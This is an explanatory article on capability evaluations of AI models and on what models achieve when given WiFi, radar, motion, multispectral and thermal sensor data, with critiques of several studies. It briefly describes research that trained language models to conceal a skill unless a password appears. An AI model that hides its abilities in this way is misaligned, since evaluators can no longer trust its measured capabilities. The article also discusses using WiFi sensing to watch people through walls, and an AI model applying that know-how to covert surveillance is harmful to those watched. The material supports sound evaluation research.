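# Testing What AI Models Can Do When Connected to New Sensors

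## What a capability evaluation tests, and how a model gains a sensor

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, especially abilities that could cause harm. Evaluators might check whether a new model can break into a protected computer network or guide a beginner through the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon. Developers run these tests before release, using the kinds of input the model accepts at that time, usually text and images, and sometimes sound.

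People then connect the model to new sensors. Researchers have given AI models readings from WiFi receivers, radars and multispectral satellites, which photograph the ground in more bands of light than the eye can see. Each of these is a sensor modality, a kind of physical measurement that a model can take in. Some of the models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose, meaning that their developers trained them for many tasks. Others are specialised for one task on one kind of data, such as recognising people by the way they walk. A new sensor may let either kind of model do something that it could not do when it was released.

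### Testing before release

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes three approaches common among its members. The quickest is to compare the new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions than a model its developer already judged safe to release, the developer may not need to test further. In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify what they think holds attackers back, and evaluators test whether the model can help overcome it. If experts think the obstacle is hands-on laboratory skill, for example, evaluators test whether the model can get a novice through a laboratory protocol. In a threat simulation, novices work through a long stretch of a mock attack, some with the model and some without, and evaluators measure how much the model raises their success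 rate.

Many AI developers have published safety frameworks that name the capabilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards, and they use evaluations to find out whether a model has any of them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, says that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on these evaluations. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the usual targets are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI research. Some developers add deception, but the list does not include watching people through a wall.

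*When does capability elicitation bound risk*, a post on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, defines a capability evaluation more exactly, as producing an upper bound on the score that particular models will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment setting. Evaluators therefore need to estimate the highest score rather than the average. The bound may not hold if somebody changes the setting, for instance by plugging in a radar.

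### Elicitation

To find the upper limit of what a model can do, evaluators have to get its best performance. They rewrite prompts, supply tools, add software that lets the model plan and retry, and sometimes train it further. This is called elicitation, and it can change a score substantially.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) ran five models on the same set of general-assistant tasks and aimed to vary only the scaffold, the software that gives a model its task and carries out its tool calls. For one model, Claude Opus 4.7, accuracy on the harder tasks differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds when attempts spoiled by a software fault are excluded, and by 14 points when they are counted as failures. Part of the gap may come from the tools, because the simplest scaffold had a web browser while the other two had web search and a text editor. The result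 is still relevant to sensors, since a sensor is also something a model can be given access to. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but on the harder tasks the strongest Anthropic model gained more from the elaborate scaffolds than the weaker Anthropic models did.

Evaluators also have no clear point at which to stop elicitation. *The Elicitation Game* cites numerous cases in which people drew hidden abilities out of a model, sometimes long after its release. The study trained language models to conceal a skill unless the prompt contained a password, which established in advance what a good elicitation method should find. Outside such an experiment, nobody knows what there is to find, and searching costs money. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one Anthropic experiment,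 in which Claude agents wrote a compiler, at about $20,000. The paper's own test, in which an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's store, cost about $1,000. Evaluators cannot repeat runs like these hundreds of times, so they fall back on standard benchmarks. These can overstate ability, because developers can train towards them, or understate it, because a capable agent can fail when a website asks it to prove that it is human.

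Published research often omits how the models were tested. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, argue that a capability claim without a description of the elicitation is a claim about one test configuration. They audited thousands of papers and found that the typical one tested models well behind the best then available. Only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through intermediate steps before they answer, disclosed whether that feature was on. A low score in an academic paper on sensing may likewise reflect an old model or a prompt that lacked detail, so we may learn little from it about what a current model could read from the signal.

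### The model and the system

A model is the trained network, and a system is the model together with its tools, inputs, software and users. A scaffold is part of the system, not the model. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. The distinction matters for testing because people only ever use systems. Even a bare benchmark run needs a prompt and a way of choosing the output, so every score measures a model in a particular set-up.

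*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, observes that much evaluation research has looked at models rather than whole systems. In its example, a model that makes up facts might invent a historical event when used on its own, a refund policy when it runs a customer-service chatbot, and might issue a wrong refund when it runs an agent with access to the accounts. The institute advises evaluators to access the system the way its users do and to reproduce its tools' outputs faithfully.

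That advice applies reasonably well to a sensor, which is one more tool whose output a tester would have to reproduce. (Anything that widens what a model can do, such as a tool or a device, is called an affordance, a term that also has a legal meaning in European rules.) But while a company testing its own hospital assistant knows which sensors are attached to it, a developer about to release a general-purpose model doesn't know which ones other people will attach later.

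### Four ways to connect a sensor

There are four ways to connect a model to a signal that is neither text nor a photograph, such as a stream of radar echoes.

The easiest way to connect a model to a sensor is to turn the signal into something the model already reads. The numbers can go into the prompt as text, or a program can draw them as a picture. *ProAgent* (2025) describes two projects, Penetrative AI and HARGPT, that put raw sensor recordings into prompts along with expert knowledge, so that a language model could recognise activities or detect a heart rate. *CSI-Agent* (2026) describes a similar project, Wi-Chat, in which the prompts explain the physics of WiFi sensing and the model names what a person in the room is doing, zero-shot (without training on labelled examples of the task). *SensingAgents* (2026) reports that language models can do such tasks with motion-sensor data when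 somebody first condenses the data into summaries or symbols, and that a single model performs poorly on noisy or conflicting readings. This method leaves the model unchanged and requires little more than a chatbot account and a recording.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training a finished model further on new data. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a general-purpose model that learns from a large collection of radiological images. For sensors, *ProAgent* cites projects such as OneLLM and SensorChat, which align sensor data with text. Inside the model, the numbers that represent a sensor reading end up close to those that represent a description of it in words, so the model can caption the reading or reason about it. Fine-tuning requires training data and some way to alter the model. The result is also, strictly speaking, a different model from the one the developer tested.

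A general-purpose model can also work without the sensor signal, using a specialised model that describes the sensor data in words, such as "one person, walking". *ProAgent* names LLMSense, AutoLife and ContextLLM as systems of this type. In these systems, it is hard to tell how much each model contributes to the result. The specialised model does the sensing, and the general-purpose model might work out someone's daily routine from a week of such labels, or it might only rephrase them as a sentence.

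The last way is to have a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software, build the connection itself. The most vivid example is Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025). In August 2025, two teams of four employees, none of them robotics experts, each programmed a robot dog, and only one team could use Claude. That team finished the tasks both teams completed in about half the time. Its largest advantage was in connecting to the robot and to its camera and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The other team believed some wrong information online, gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint. Two teams on one day are a small sample, but the later comparison between the teams and a model working alone does not depend much on the difference between the teams. Claude Opus 4.1, working alone, had also failed to connect. The later *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman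 and Troy, 2026) repeated the exercise with Claude Opus 4.7 alone. The model took under ten minutes to complete four tasks that had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the team without it 361. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. The model still could not get the robot to bring the ball back. Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics between the two tests.

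Radio signals can be harder for a model to work with than an off-the-shelf robot. In *OctoSense*, Hou, Zhang and Wu (2026) asked a coding agent running OpenAI's gpt-5.3-codex to rebuild a program that prepares WiFi recordings for a neural network. The recordings were channel state information (CSI), a WiFi receiver's record of how the signal weakened and lagged on its way through a room. The agent used all 15 of its test attempts and failed. One of its errors was to discard half of the frequency spectrum. This does no harm with a signal made of real numbers, because the two halves mirror each other, but CSI consists of complex numbers and its two halves differ. When the agent could use the researchers' own library of processing steps, it passed on the first attempt with well under half as many tokens. The comparison illustrates elicitation, because the same model failed or succeeded depending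 on the tools it was given. However, the researchers who ran it had built the library themselves and tried each condition only once, in March 2026, and coding agents have improved a great deal since.

In practice, the four ways mix. For example, a coding agent could download a specialised model, run it on radar data and paste the output into a chatbot's prompt.

### The same sensors, for care and for spying

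Much of this technology began in medicine and care. MIT Technology Review's *How Wi-Fi sensing became usable tech* opens with the engineer Neal Patwari lying in a hospital bed more than a decade ago while 20 radio transceivers around him picked up the rise and fall of his chest. Researchers from MIT later showed President Obama a prototype that detected falls. A 96-year-old woman in New Jersey agreed to have WiFi sensors in her flat so her son could see that she was up and about. Radar devices already monitor breathing at the bedside in homes and heart rates in hospitals. Multispectral sensors in orbit map crops, forests and floodwater.

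Nearly every one of these uses has a harmful counterpart. A sensor that can detect that an elderly woman has got up can also detect when a house is empty. Police, border guards and soldiers already use radar that detects people through walls, and a satellite that maps fields can map a military base. WiFi sensing can also be done without the knowledge of the people in the room. Encryption protects the data that the waves carry, but anyone nearby with a receiver can study the waves themselves. Patwari told MIT Technology Review that someone outside a house could learn where people are walking inside it, and maybe who they are. With enough skill and the right equipment, an eavesdropper might recover keystrokes or speech, though he thought that looking through the window would work better for now.

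A benign use sometimes requires the worrying ability. An algorithm can have difficulty distinguishing a grandmother's fall from a child jumping off the sofa, so researchers have tried to make WiFi systems identify people by their gait or breathing. One industry executive estimated in early 2024 that at least 30 million homes had some form of WiFi sensing available, although nobody had yet brought a commercially viable WiFi fall detector to market.

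It is unclear what AI models add to this. A general-purpose model might get no more out of a radio signal than an older, specialised program does, in which case the danger lies in the sensor and the model's release tests have missed little. Or it might let anyone who can type a request do what otherwise takes an expert. Developers mostly have test results for the model without the sensor. Do those results predict what the model can do with it?

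## Wi-Chat: chatbots reading WiFi signals

The simplest way to find out what a chatbot can get from a WiFi receiver is to paste the receiver's readings into the prompt. Zhang, Ren and colleagues did this in *Wi-Chat* (February 2025) with OpenAI's GPT-4o and several other language models. Their best combination of model and prompt correctly named what a person in the room was doing 90% of the time, although nobody had trained the model to read radio signals. Most of this accuracy probably has a more mundane explanation than an ability that release tests on text and photographs would have missed, but understanding why requires some physics.

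### What a WiFi receiver records

A WiFi signal reaches a laptop by many paths at once. Part of it travels straight from the transmitter, and the rest bounces off walls, furniture and people on the way. The paths differ in length, so the copies arrive slightly out of step and the receiver picks up their sum. A receiver has to measure this distortion anyway, because it needs to correct for it before it can decode the data. The measurement is the CSI, which Zhang and colleagues write as:

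H(f,t) = Σ aᵢ · exp(−j2πdᵢ(t)/λ)

Here f is the frequency, t is the time and λ is the wavelength. Path i has length dᵢ, and aᵢ measures how much the signal weakened along it. Each path can be pictured as an arrow. The arrow's length is the strength of that copy of the signal, and the exponential gives the arrow's direction, which turns through a full circle whenever the path grows by one wavelength. Laying all the arrows end to end gives H, the arrow from the start of the first to the tip of the last. The length of H is the amplitude of the CSI, and its direction is the phase.

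In an empty room the paths stay the same, so H stays nearly constant. When somebody moves, the paths that bounce off their body change length, which makes the arrows for those paths turn. If we simplify the body to a single reflection, H is the sum of a fixed arrow for everything that stands still and a turning arrow for the body. The amplitude is highest when the two arrows point the same way and lowest when they point in opposite directions.

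The laptops in the Wi-Chat experiment used a frequency of 5.32 GHz, which has a wavelength of about 5.6 cm. Walking half a metre can lengthen the reflected path by 1 m, because the signal travels to the body and back. The arrow then turns almost 18 times, and the amplitude passes about 18 peaks. If breathing changes the path by 1 cm, the arrow turns only about 64 degrees and the amplitude covers just part of its range.

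How much breathing changes the amplitude depends on where the person is. If the reflection is a fifth as strong as the rest of the signal, a 64-degree turn in its phase centred on a peak changes the amplitude by about 6% of its full range, while the same turn halfway between a peak and a trough changes it by about half. Moving a sleeper by a centimetre or so can therefore make their breathing easy to see in the amplitude or almost invisible.

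A fall is as large a movement as walking, but it lasts only about half a second. The peaks it produces in the signal are close together, and after software smooths the signal, they look like one big spike followed by calm.

### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues recorded volunteers in a bedroom, a kitchen and a living room over two months. The recordings covered four categories: walking, falling, breathing and an empty room. They cut the recordings into 393 five-second segments, each containing a single activity. They used 275 to train specialised systems for comparison and kept 118 for testing.

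The chatbots received each test segment as a list of numbers or as a plot. Some prompts only named the four categories. Others explained what each activity does to the signal, led the model through the analysis step by step, or included four solved examples.

The list of numbers must have held only a fraction of the signal. The laptops recorded 1,000 packets a second on 30 frequencies, or 150,000 readings per segment for one pair of antennas. *CSI-Agent* reports that a smaller sample, of 56,000 readings, takes about 112,000 tokens as text. At that rate, a Wi-Chat segment would need about 300,000 tokens, but the published prompts have room for one series of amplitudes.

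GPT-4o had an accuracy of 0.62 when given numbers and no examples. Its F1, a measure that drops when a model does badly on some categories, was 0.42, which suggests that it rarely recognised at least one of the four categories. Adding four examples raised its accuracy to 0.77. The best chatbot result, 0.90, came from the smaller GPT-4o-mini when it was given plots and step-by-step instructions. The specialised systems did better after training. A neural network that read the plots and CARM, a system from 2015, both scored 0.98, and E-eyes, from 2014, classified every test segment correctly.

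The same kind of step-by-step prompt that worked with plots made both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini worse when they received numbers. This suggests that the successful model was reading a line chart, a skill developers already test.

### How much of the 90% came from the model

Zhang and colleagues compare the chatbots with eight "zero-shot" rivals, which scored between 0.23 and 0.28. These rivals were the specialised systems and some standard machine-learning models with the training left out. An untrained network answers more or less at random, and random answers to a question with four options are right a quarter of the time. Somebody who answered "breathing" every time would have scored 0.31, because 37 of the 118 test segments were breathing. The comparison therefore shows that GPT-4o beats guessing and very little else. (The choice of baseline is a problem in other sensor experiments too.)

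The prompts also contained much of the reasoning needed to interpret the signals. In the step-by-step version, a signal that barely varies suggests an empty room, and one that changes smoothly within a moderate range ("e.g., less than 5") suggests breathing. One large peak followed by calm suggests a fall, and several large peaks suggest walking. A programmer could turn these rules into a few lines of code that measure the range and count the peaks. The researchers did not test such a program, so we don't know whether the model added anything to the rules. The threshold of 5 also depends on the equipment and the units, so it may not work in another house.

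The test was also small. With 118 segments, the 95% confidence interval for the score of 0.90 runs from about 0.83 to 0.94, and the interval for GPT-4o's 0.62 runs from 0.53 to 0.70. These ranges are probably too narrow, because they assume independent segments when the segments came from the same few rooms, and because 0.90 was the best of more than a dozen combinations of model, prompt and format that the researchers scored on the same test set. The trained systems' near-perfect scores may also overstate how well they work, since the researchers split the segments at random and WiFi models often fail in rooms they were not trained in.

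*Zero-Fi* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a later paper written partly by people who built Wi-Chat, says that Wi-Chat's dependence on hand-written descriptions of the signal has confined it to four activities. Wi-Chat also needs someone to cut the recording into pieces that each hold one activity, but people at home do not pause between activities.

So the chatbot sensed nothing that a system from 2014 could not. It removed the need to collect labelled training data, which in this experiment meant 275 five-second segments, or only about 23 minutes of recording. This is a small convenience for someone installing a fall detector in their own home. It could matter more to an eavesdropper, who cannot ask the people next door to walk, fall and lie still. But the eavesdropper would still need a suitable receiver, the software to extract CSI and enough knowledge of radio to write the prompt.

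### Motion sensors and radar

Two earlier projects, Penetrative AI (2024) and HARGPT (2024), also put raw sensor recordings into prompts. HARGPT used accelerometers and gyroscopes, the motion sensors found in phones and watches. *RAG-HAR+* (2026) reports that this kind of direct prompting performs worse when the activities are more alike or the sensor has more channels.

Konak (September 2026) ran a stricter test in *More Features Are Not More Evidence*, using accelerometer readings from 1,800 five-second windows in three public datasets. Each prompt gave Claude Sonnet 5 a list of possible activities and up to 32 summary statistics of the readings, such as the average and the dominant frequency. Unlike the best Wi-Chat prompts, these prompts did not describe what any activity looks like in the data.

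| Dataset | Activities | Guessing | Claude Sonnet 5 | Trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISDM (smartwatch) | 18 | 6% | 13–15% | 69–71% |
| UCI341 (phone) | 6 | 17% | 29–33% | 89–91% |
| PAMAP2 (wrist sensor) | 12 | 8% | 18–24% | 74–80% |

Claude did better than guessing on all three datasets but far worse than the trained classifiers. One of those classifiers, a random forest (a standard method that combines many decision trees), scored 71%, 89% and 80% using the same 32 statistics. The prompt therefore contained enough information for much better results, but Claude failed to use it effectively.

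Konak also tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses between options instead of writing text. Jev's accuracy depended heavily on how the readings were presented. With 20 statistics it scored slightly above chance, but with all 32 it answered "walking" for 899 of the 900 smartwatch windows. Adding a description that labelled many of the values "low", "moderate" or "high" recovered some of the lost accuracy, although the description contained no new measurements.

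Radar gave similar results. In *Can Language Models Understand mmWave Data?*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote out radar reflections as lists of points, each with a position, a strength, and a speed towards or away from the radar. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 multiple-choice questions about what a person was doing. Without examples, the models identified 26–29% of actions correctly. Examples and step-by-step reasoning raised this to 36–38%.

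One Wi-Chat task is easier to interpret because it has only two possible answers: the person moved to another spot or stayed put. Without examples, GPT-4o was right for 92% of the people who moved and 4% of those who stayed. It labeled almost everyone as having moved, and its average of 48% is about what random guessing would get. With examples and step-by-step reasoning, it was right for 73% of those who moved and 68% of those who stayed, so it could extract some information from the points once the prompt showed it how to read them. Using a newer model helped much less than improving the prompt. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on action recognition by 0.2 percentage points without examples and by 1.4 with the best prompts.

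Shin and colleagues also gave GPT-4o ordinary video of the same scenes, which is the most important comparison for judging a sensor. GPT-4o did better with video in normal and furnished rooms, but better with radar in the dark or when something blocked the view. Radar added something in those conditions, though from a low base.

Medical signals also seem to be hard. *PhysioBench* (2026) covers heart, brain and other recordings, and reports limited zero-shot performance across several kinds of language model. Models built specifically to take in series of numbers scored near or below a random baseline.

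The low scores from pasting numbers into a prompt are not reassuring, because they are a poor guide to what a system built around the same model can do. Konak allowed no tools or examples, and Claude typically answered in about a second and a half, which left little time for reasoning. Instead of reading thousands of amplitudes as text, a current model that can run code could write a program to filter the signal and count the peaks, or download labelled recordings and train a classifier. The coding agent in *OctoSense* was able to prepare CSI once it had a library of processing steps.

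### Systems trained on WiFi data

Most WiFi researchers no longer use an unmodified chatbot to read the signal. The systems they published in 2026 include a part trained on CSI, so the meaning of "zero-shot" has changed. Wi-Chat used it to mean that the model had no training on WiFi data for the task, while newer papers usually mean that the system trained on many WiFi recordings but not on any of the activities in the test.

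*WirelessSenseLLM* (Keya, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a chatbot. It joins a network that processes CSI to Vicuna-7B, a small open language model. In the first stage of training, an adapter between the two learned to place each WiFi recording near a written description of the same movement. To produce these descriptions, one AI model captioned video filmed at the same time as the recordings, GPT-4 improved the captions and people checked them. In the second stage, the researchers fine-tuned Vicuna itself to answer questions about the movements. The training set contained about 90,000 pairs of WiFi recordings and text.

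The resulting system does not need anyone to cut the recording into single activities. On activities left out of its training, it scored 0.67 with a basic prompt, 0.89 with examples in the prompt and 0.92 with step-by-step reasoning. The 0.92 is not directly comparable with Wi-Chat's 0.90, because the tests used different recordings and activities, and Keya and colleagues did not run an unmodified chatbot on their recordings.

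The system's free-form descriptions were much less reliable than its choice of labels. GPT-4o, used as a judge, accepted a third of its answers about a single person, including 75% of those about basic facts but only 8% of those about which body parts were moving. With four people in the room, the overall acceptance rate fell to 22%. The researchers caution that they used only one sensor arrangement and few environments.

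WirelessSenseLLM can describe movement from WiFi even though its language model, Vicuna-7B, is far behind current models. Evaluators who tested Vicuna-7B for dangerous capabilities at its release would have found little of interest. The ability to describe movement came from the added network and the 90,000 training pairs.

Wi-Chat used human-written descriptions of the activities and had a chatbot read the signal. In Zero-Fi, Shen and colleagues instead had ChatGPT 5.5 write the descriptions, and trained a separate network to match WiFi signals to them. The descriptions break each activity into movements of the head, arms, torso and legs. "Answering the phone" and "combing hair" have little in common as labels, but both involve moving an arm towards the head. A network that has learned how this movement affects the signal can recognise it in an activity it wasn't trained on.

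The researchers trained the network on 68 activities and tested it on seven others, repeating this with six random selections. It averaged 69.6% accuracy, compared with about 14% for guessing. When they replaced ChatGPT's descriptions with plain labels, accuracy fell to 48.5%. The descriptions therefore added 21 percentage points, although ChatGPT never received a radio signal. This sort of contribution is easy to overlook because describing how people move looks harmless when the chatbot is tested alone.

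Shen and colleagues also used the phase, which Wi-Chat ignored. Cheap WiFi hardware adds random errors to the phase, but antennas on the same device share these errors, so combining the readings of two antennas cancels them. After this correction, phase alone gave 65% accuracy, compared with 61% for amplitude alone. The test showed that the system can handle new activities, but it included people and rooms from the training data, so we don't know how well the system would work in a new house.

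*AM-FM* is further from a chatbot because it contains no language model. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a network with only 5 million parameters on 9.2 million unlabelled CSI samples that they recorded over 439 days in 11 environments. The network learned to match altered copies of the same sample, restore missing stretches of signal and predict how regularly the signal repeats, as it does when somebody walks or breathes. The researchers then used labelled data to adapt it to nine tasks, including detecting falls, locating people and telling individuals apart. On the eight tasks with a fixed set of answers, it scored above 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

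AM-FM does not accept questions in words, but a chatbot could call a network like it as a tool. The chatbot's own score on raw CSI would then hardly matter.

It is less clear how much the unlabelled data helped. On falls, the same network scored 0.916 when trained from scratch and 0.919 with pre-training. On activity recognition, it scored 0.527 from scratch and 0.923 with pre-training. The 0.527 is so close to guessing that the training run may have failed, and a larger pre-trained version of AM-FM did just as badly on that task, at 0.524. In *Towards Generalizable Wireless Sensing Models via Pre-training on Multi-Source Datasets*, Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026) found much smaller gains on different tests, 4.5% for WiFi and 10.3% for radar. They used public data, and they list AM-FM's training data as proprietary, which makes its larger gains hard for others to check.

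*CSI-Agent* gives the most direct measurement of what a general-purpose model adds when specialised software does the sensing. The language model reads a summary of how well several processing methods recognise each activity in a new setting, then chooses which one to use, without ever receiving the signal itself. Across five tests with new rooms, users or devices, the best earlier method had an average F1 of 32.3%, and the full system reached 48.9%. When the researchers replaced the language model with a fixed rule, the system still reached 46.0%, so the model accounted for about three of the nearly 17 points gained. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models scored within half a point of one another. However, all four were small models choosing from a short list of methods, and a frontier model free to write its own signal processing might add more.

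## Gemini 2.5 reading multispectral satellite images

The chatbots in Wi-Chat did best when the researchers drew the WiFi signal as a plot. *Zero-Shot Multi-Spectral Learning* (Mallya, Gigi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, used the same approach with satellite data. The team turned infrared measurements into coloured pictures and showed them to Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model trained on ordinary colour images. The pictures made Gemini somewhat better at recognising what covers the ground, but a follow-up study found that it did almost as well without the infrared when given a better prompt.

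### What the extra bands record

An ordinary digital camera measures three bands of light: red, green and blue. Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission whose images are free to download, records 13. These include bands in the near-infrared, just beyond visible red light, and in the short-wave infrared, at longer wavelengths. Each pixel covers a square of ground 10 metres wide in the sharpest bands and 60 metres wide in the coarsest.

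Materials that look alike to the eye can reflect these bands very differently. Chlorophyll absorbs red light and the inside of a leaf scatters near-infrared, so healthy plants look dark in red and bright in near-infrared. Water absorbs infrared, so it looks almost black in those bands. In *Unlocking Multi-Spectral Data with Gemini*, a guide for software developers, Mallya and Angelova (2025) explain that short-wave infrared passes through smoke and helps identify recently burned ground.

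A common way to use these differences is the normalised difference vegetation index, or NDVI:

NDVI = (NIR − red) / (NIR + red)

Here NIR and red are the fractions of near-infrared and red light that a patch of ground reflects. For illustration, suppose a leafy patch reflects 50% of the near-infrared and 5% of the red. Its NDVI is (0.50 − 0.05) / (0.50 + 0.05) = 0.82. If a patch of bare soil reflects 30% and 20%, its NDVI is (0.30 − 0.20) / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.20. Dividing by the sum cancels differences in brightness, so if a shadow halves both readings, the index stays the same.

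The Google experiment uses two similar indices. The water index, NDWI, compares green light with near-infrared, and the moisture index, NDMI, compares near-infrared with short-wave infrared.

### Twelve bands in six pictures

Gemini accepts pictures but not files with twelve bands. Mallya and colleagues therefore made six pictures of each scene:

- a normal colour photograph
- a false-colour photograph that shows near-infrared as red, red as green and green as blue
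- a map of the vegetation index, coloured red, yellow and green
- a map of the water index, coloured white to blue
- two maps of the moisture index, one for each short-wave infrared band

The prompt listed the twelve bands and which of them went into each picture, with a note that the moisture maps help identify wet and dry areas. It then gave a numbered list of land types, and Gemini had to answer with the numbers that applied. The six pictures use only seven of the twelve bands, so Gemini received only the names of the other five.

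Nobody retrained or altered the model. Mallya and colleagues say that its training included no specialised multispectral data, although it had probably seen some vegetation maps and false-colour photographs from the web. Google published a code notebook that others can copy, and Mallya and Angelova promise that developers can build a prototype in "hours, not weeks" without deep expertise in satellite imagery.

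### What the infrared added

The researchers used two public sets of satellite images, BigEarthNet and EuroSat. A BigEarthNet image can show several types of land, so they scored Gemini with F1, which combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of the true land types it found. Each EuroSat image has one correct answer out of ten options.

| Test | Colour photograph only | All six pictures |
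|---|---|---|
| BigEarthNet, 43 land types (F1) | 0.388 | 0.429 |
| BigEarthNet, 19 land types (F1) | 0.414 | 0.453 |
| EuroSat, 10 land types (accuracy) | 66.3% | 69.1% |

On BigEarthNet, the infrared mainly helped Gemini find land types it had missed. In the test with 43 types, it found 36% of those present instead of 31%, while the share of its answers that were right barely changed. On EuroSat, the extra pictures removed about one error in twelve. In one example, Gemini mistook a blue-green river for a forest when it had only the colour photograph, but identified it correctly when it also had the infrared pictures.

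Models fine-tuned on EuroSat reach accuracies above 90%. Mallya and colleagues suggest that Gemini scored lower partly because some categories, such as "annual crop" and "permanent crop", are hard to tell apart without examples. More spectral bands may not help much in distinguishing them.

To find out which pictures mattered, the researchers added them in stages on 1,000 BigEarthNet images:

| Pictures | F1, 43 land types | F1, 19 land types |
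|---|---|---|
| Colour photograph | 0.406 | 0.410 |
| Colour and NDVI | 0.415 | 0.448 |
| Colour, NDVI and NDWI | 0.437 | 0.442 |
| All six | 0.462 | 0.479 |

Gemini 2.5 did best with all six pictures in both versions of the test, but the contribution of each picture is unclear. The vegetation map accounts for more than half of the gain with 19 land types and only about a sixth of it with 43. The water map helped in one version and slightly hurt in the other. With so few test images, some of these differences may be noise.

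A bigger problem with the comparison is that the prompt changed along with the sensor data. The sensor gain is the change in a model's score when it gets a new sensor's data and everything else stays fixed. With six pictures, Gemini also received an explanation of what they showed, while with the colour photograph alone it received little more than the question.

The follow-up came closer to isolating the sensor. Kim, Mallya and Angelova (2026), in *Unlocking Multi-Spectral Data for Multi-Modal Models*, told Gemini to propose two or three land types, look for evidence of each in the pictures and only then decide. They tried this prompt with and without the infrared, using 19 land types:

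| Prompt | Colour photograph only | All six pictures | Gain from the extra pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.410 | 0.479 | 0.069 |
| Propose and verify | 0.529 | 0.534 | 0.005 |

Gemini scored higher with the better prompt and an ordinary photograph than with the original prompt and all the infrared data. Kim and colleagues report a gain of 0.11 from combining multispectral data with their reasoning method, but this table suggests that nearly all of it came from better elicitation through the reasoning method. Somebody who had tested Gemini thoroughly on colour photographs would have come very close to predicting its score with infrared. On EuroSat, Gemini reached 72.7% with the new prompt and all six pictures, but Kim and colleagues give no score for the new prompt with colour alone, so we can't tell how much the infrared contributed.

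Connecting the infrared data took almost no effort and improved the results very little. I would not extend that finding to every use of infrared, because colour photographs already work fairly well for identifying land cover. Infrared should matter more when colour is misleading, for example when green netting over a vehicle matches the surrounding leaves to the eye but not in near-infrared. Neither Google paper tested such a case. A EuroSat image is 64 pixels wide and covers about 640 metres, so a lorry is about the size of a single pixel or smaller.

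### Hundreds of bands

Hyperspectral cameras split light into far more bands than Sentinel-2 does, often hundreds, which can help distinguish materials of the same colour. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond RGB*, wrote 19,337 questions about hyperspectral images, many designed so that colour alone would not be enough to answer them. They gave 17 models a colour photograph, grey pictures summarising the variation across all the bands, and a written report of measurements.

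Average accuracy rose from 38.90% with the photograph alone to 40.95% with all the inputs, where guessing would score about 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 40.95% to 44.01%, and GPT-5.4 mini from 39.88% to 44.28%. In a stricter check on three models, the researchers kept the number of pictures the same and changed only whether the grey pictures summarised the visible bands or the full spectrum. Including the invisible bands then raised accuracy by between 0.47 and 0.86 percentage points. A short instruction on how to combine the different inputs raised it more, by an average of 2.77 points across five models.

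Specialised training does not guarantee that a model can use bands beyond visible light. *BigEarthNet.txt* (Herzog, Adler and colleagues, 2026) tested two satellite-image models that accept such data. EarthDial fell from 33% to 8% on multiple-choice questions when it received twelve bands instead of three. EarthMind improved by one point when it received radar as well as the twelve bands. GPT-5.2 scored 35% with colour images alone, about the same as EarthMind with radar and all twelve bands. Herzog and colleagues blame the two specialised models' training data, which consisted largely of colour images. When they adapted a small open model to take all the bands and fine-tuned it on their own data, it improved on every type of task. *HyperGPT* (2026) similarly reports that a model trained on hyperspectral images usually outperforms existing general-purpose models.

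### Thermal cameras

Near-infrared pictures mostly show reflected sunlight, but a thermal camera records the heat that objects give off, so it works in complete darkness. *SPARK* (2024), an early benchmark, tested models with 6,248 questions about thermal, depth and X-ray images and found that the models tended to treat them as ordinary photographs. A thermal image of a warm cup looks much like a photograph of a bright cup, so a model must interpret brightness as heat to read the thermal image correctly.

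Newer models are better at reading thermal images. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on them. When asked which of two people had the warmer forehead, nose or chest, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 57% of the time, only a little better than guessing, while Gemini 3 Pro reached 74% and people 84%. In another task, models used the colour scale beside the image to read the temperature at a marked point. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 3.3°C on average, people by 2.7°C and Gemini 3 Pro by 1.9°C. Fine-tuning cut the error of Qwen-VL 2.5, a small open model, from 2.9°C to 1.6°C. Evaluators who relied on the 2025 results would have underestimated what the next generation could do with the same camera.

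A model can score highly on thermal images without using the heat. In *Right Answer, Wrong Heat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 82.8% on *IF-Bench* (2025), a set of 680 multiple-choice questions about 499 infrared images. Across 11 models, however, an average of 36.9% of the correct answers came with explanations that were not properly based on the infrared evidence, many of which cited colour, material or texture instead. The strongest models gave such explanations much less often, but the judges were GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were also among the models tested. The researchers checked the judges against human ratings of only 48 answers.

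Huang and colleagues then replaced each infrared image with an artificial version that looked like a normal photograph. Average accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.6% to 70.0%. Many of the questions are about the scene or the people in it, and shapes are often enough to answer them. The artificial photographs kept those shapes because they were made from the infrared images. The test therefore does not show what a thermal camera adds to a normal one, which would capture very little in the dark.

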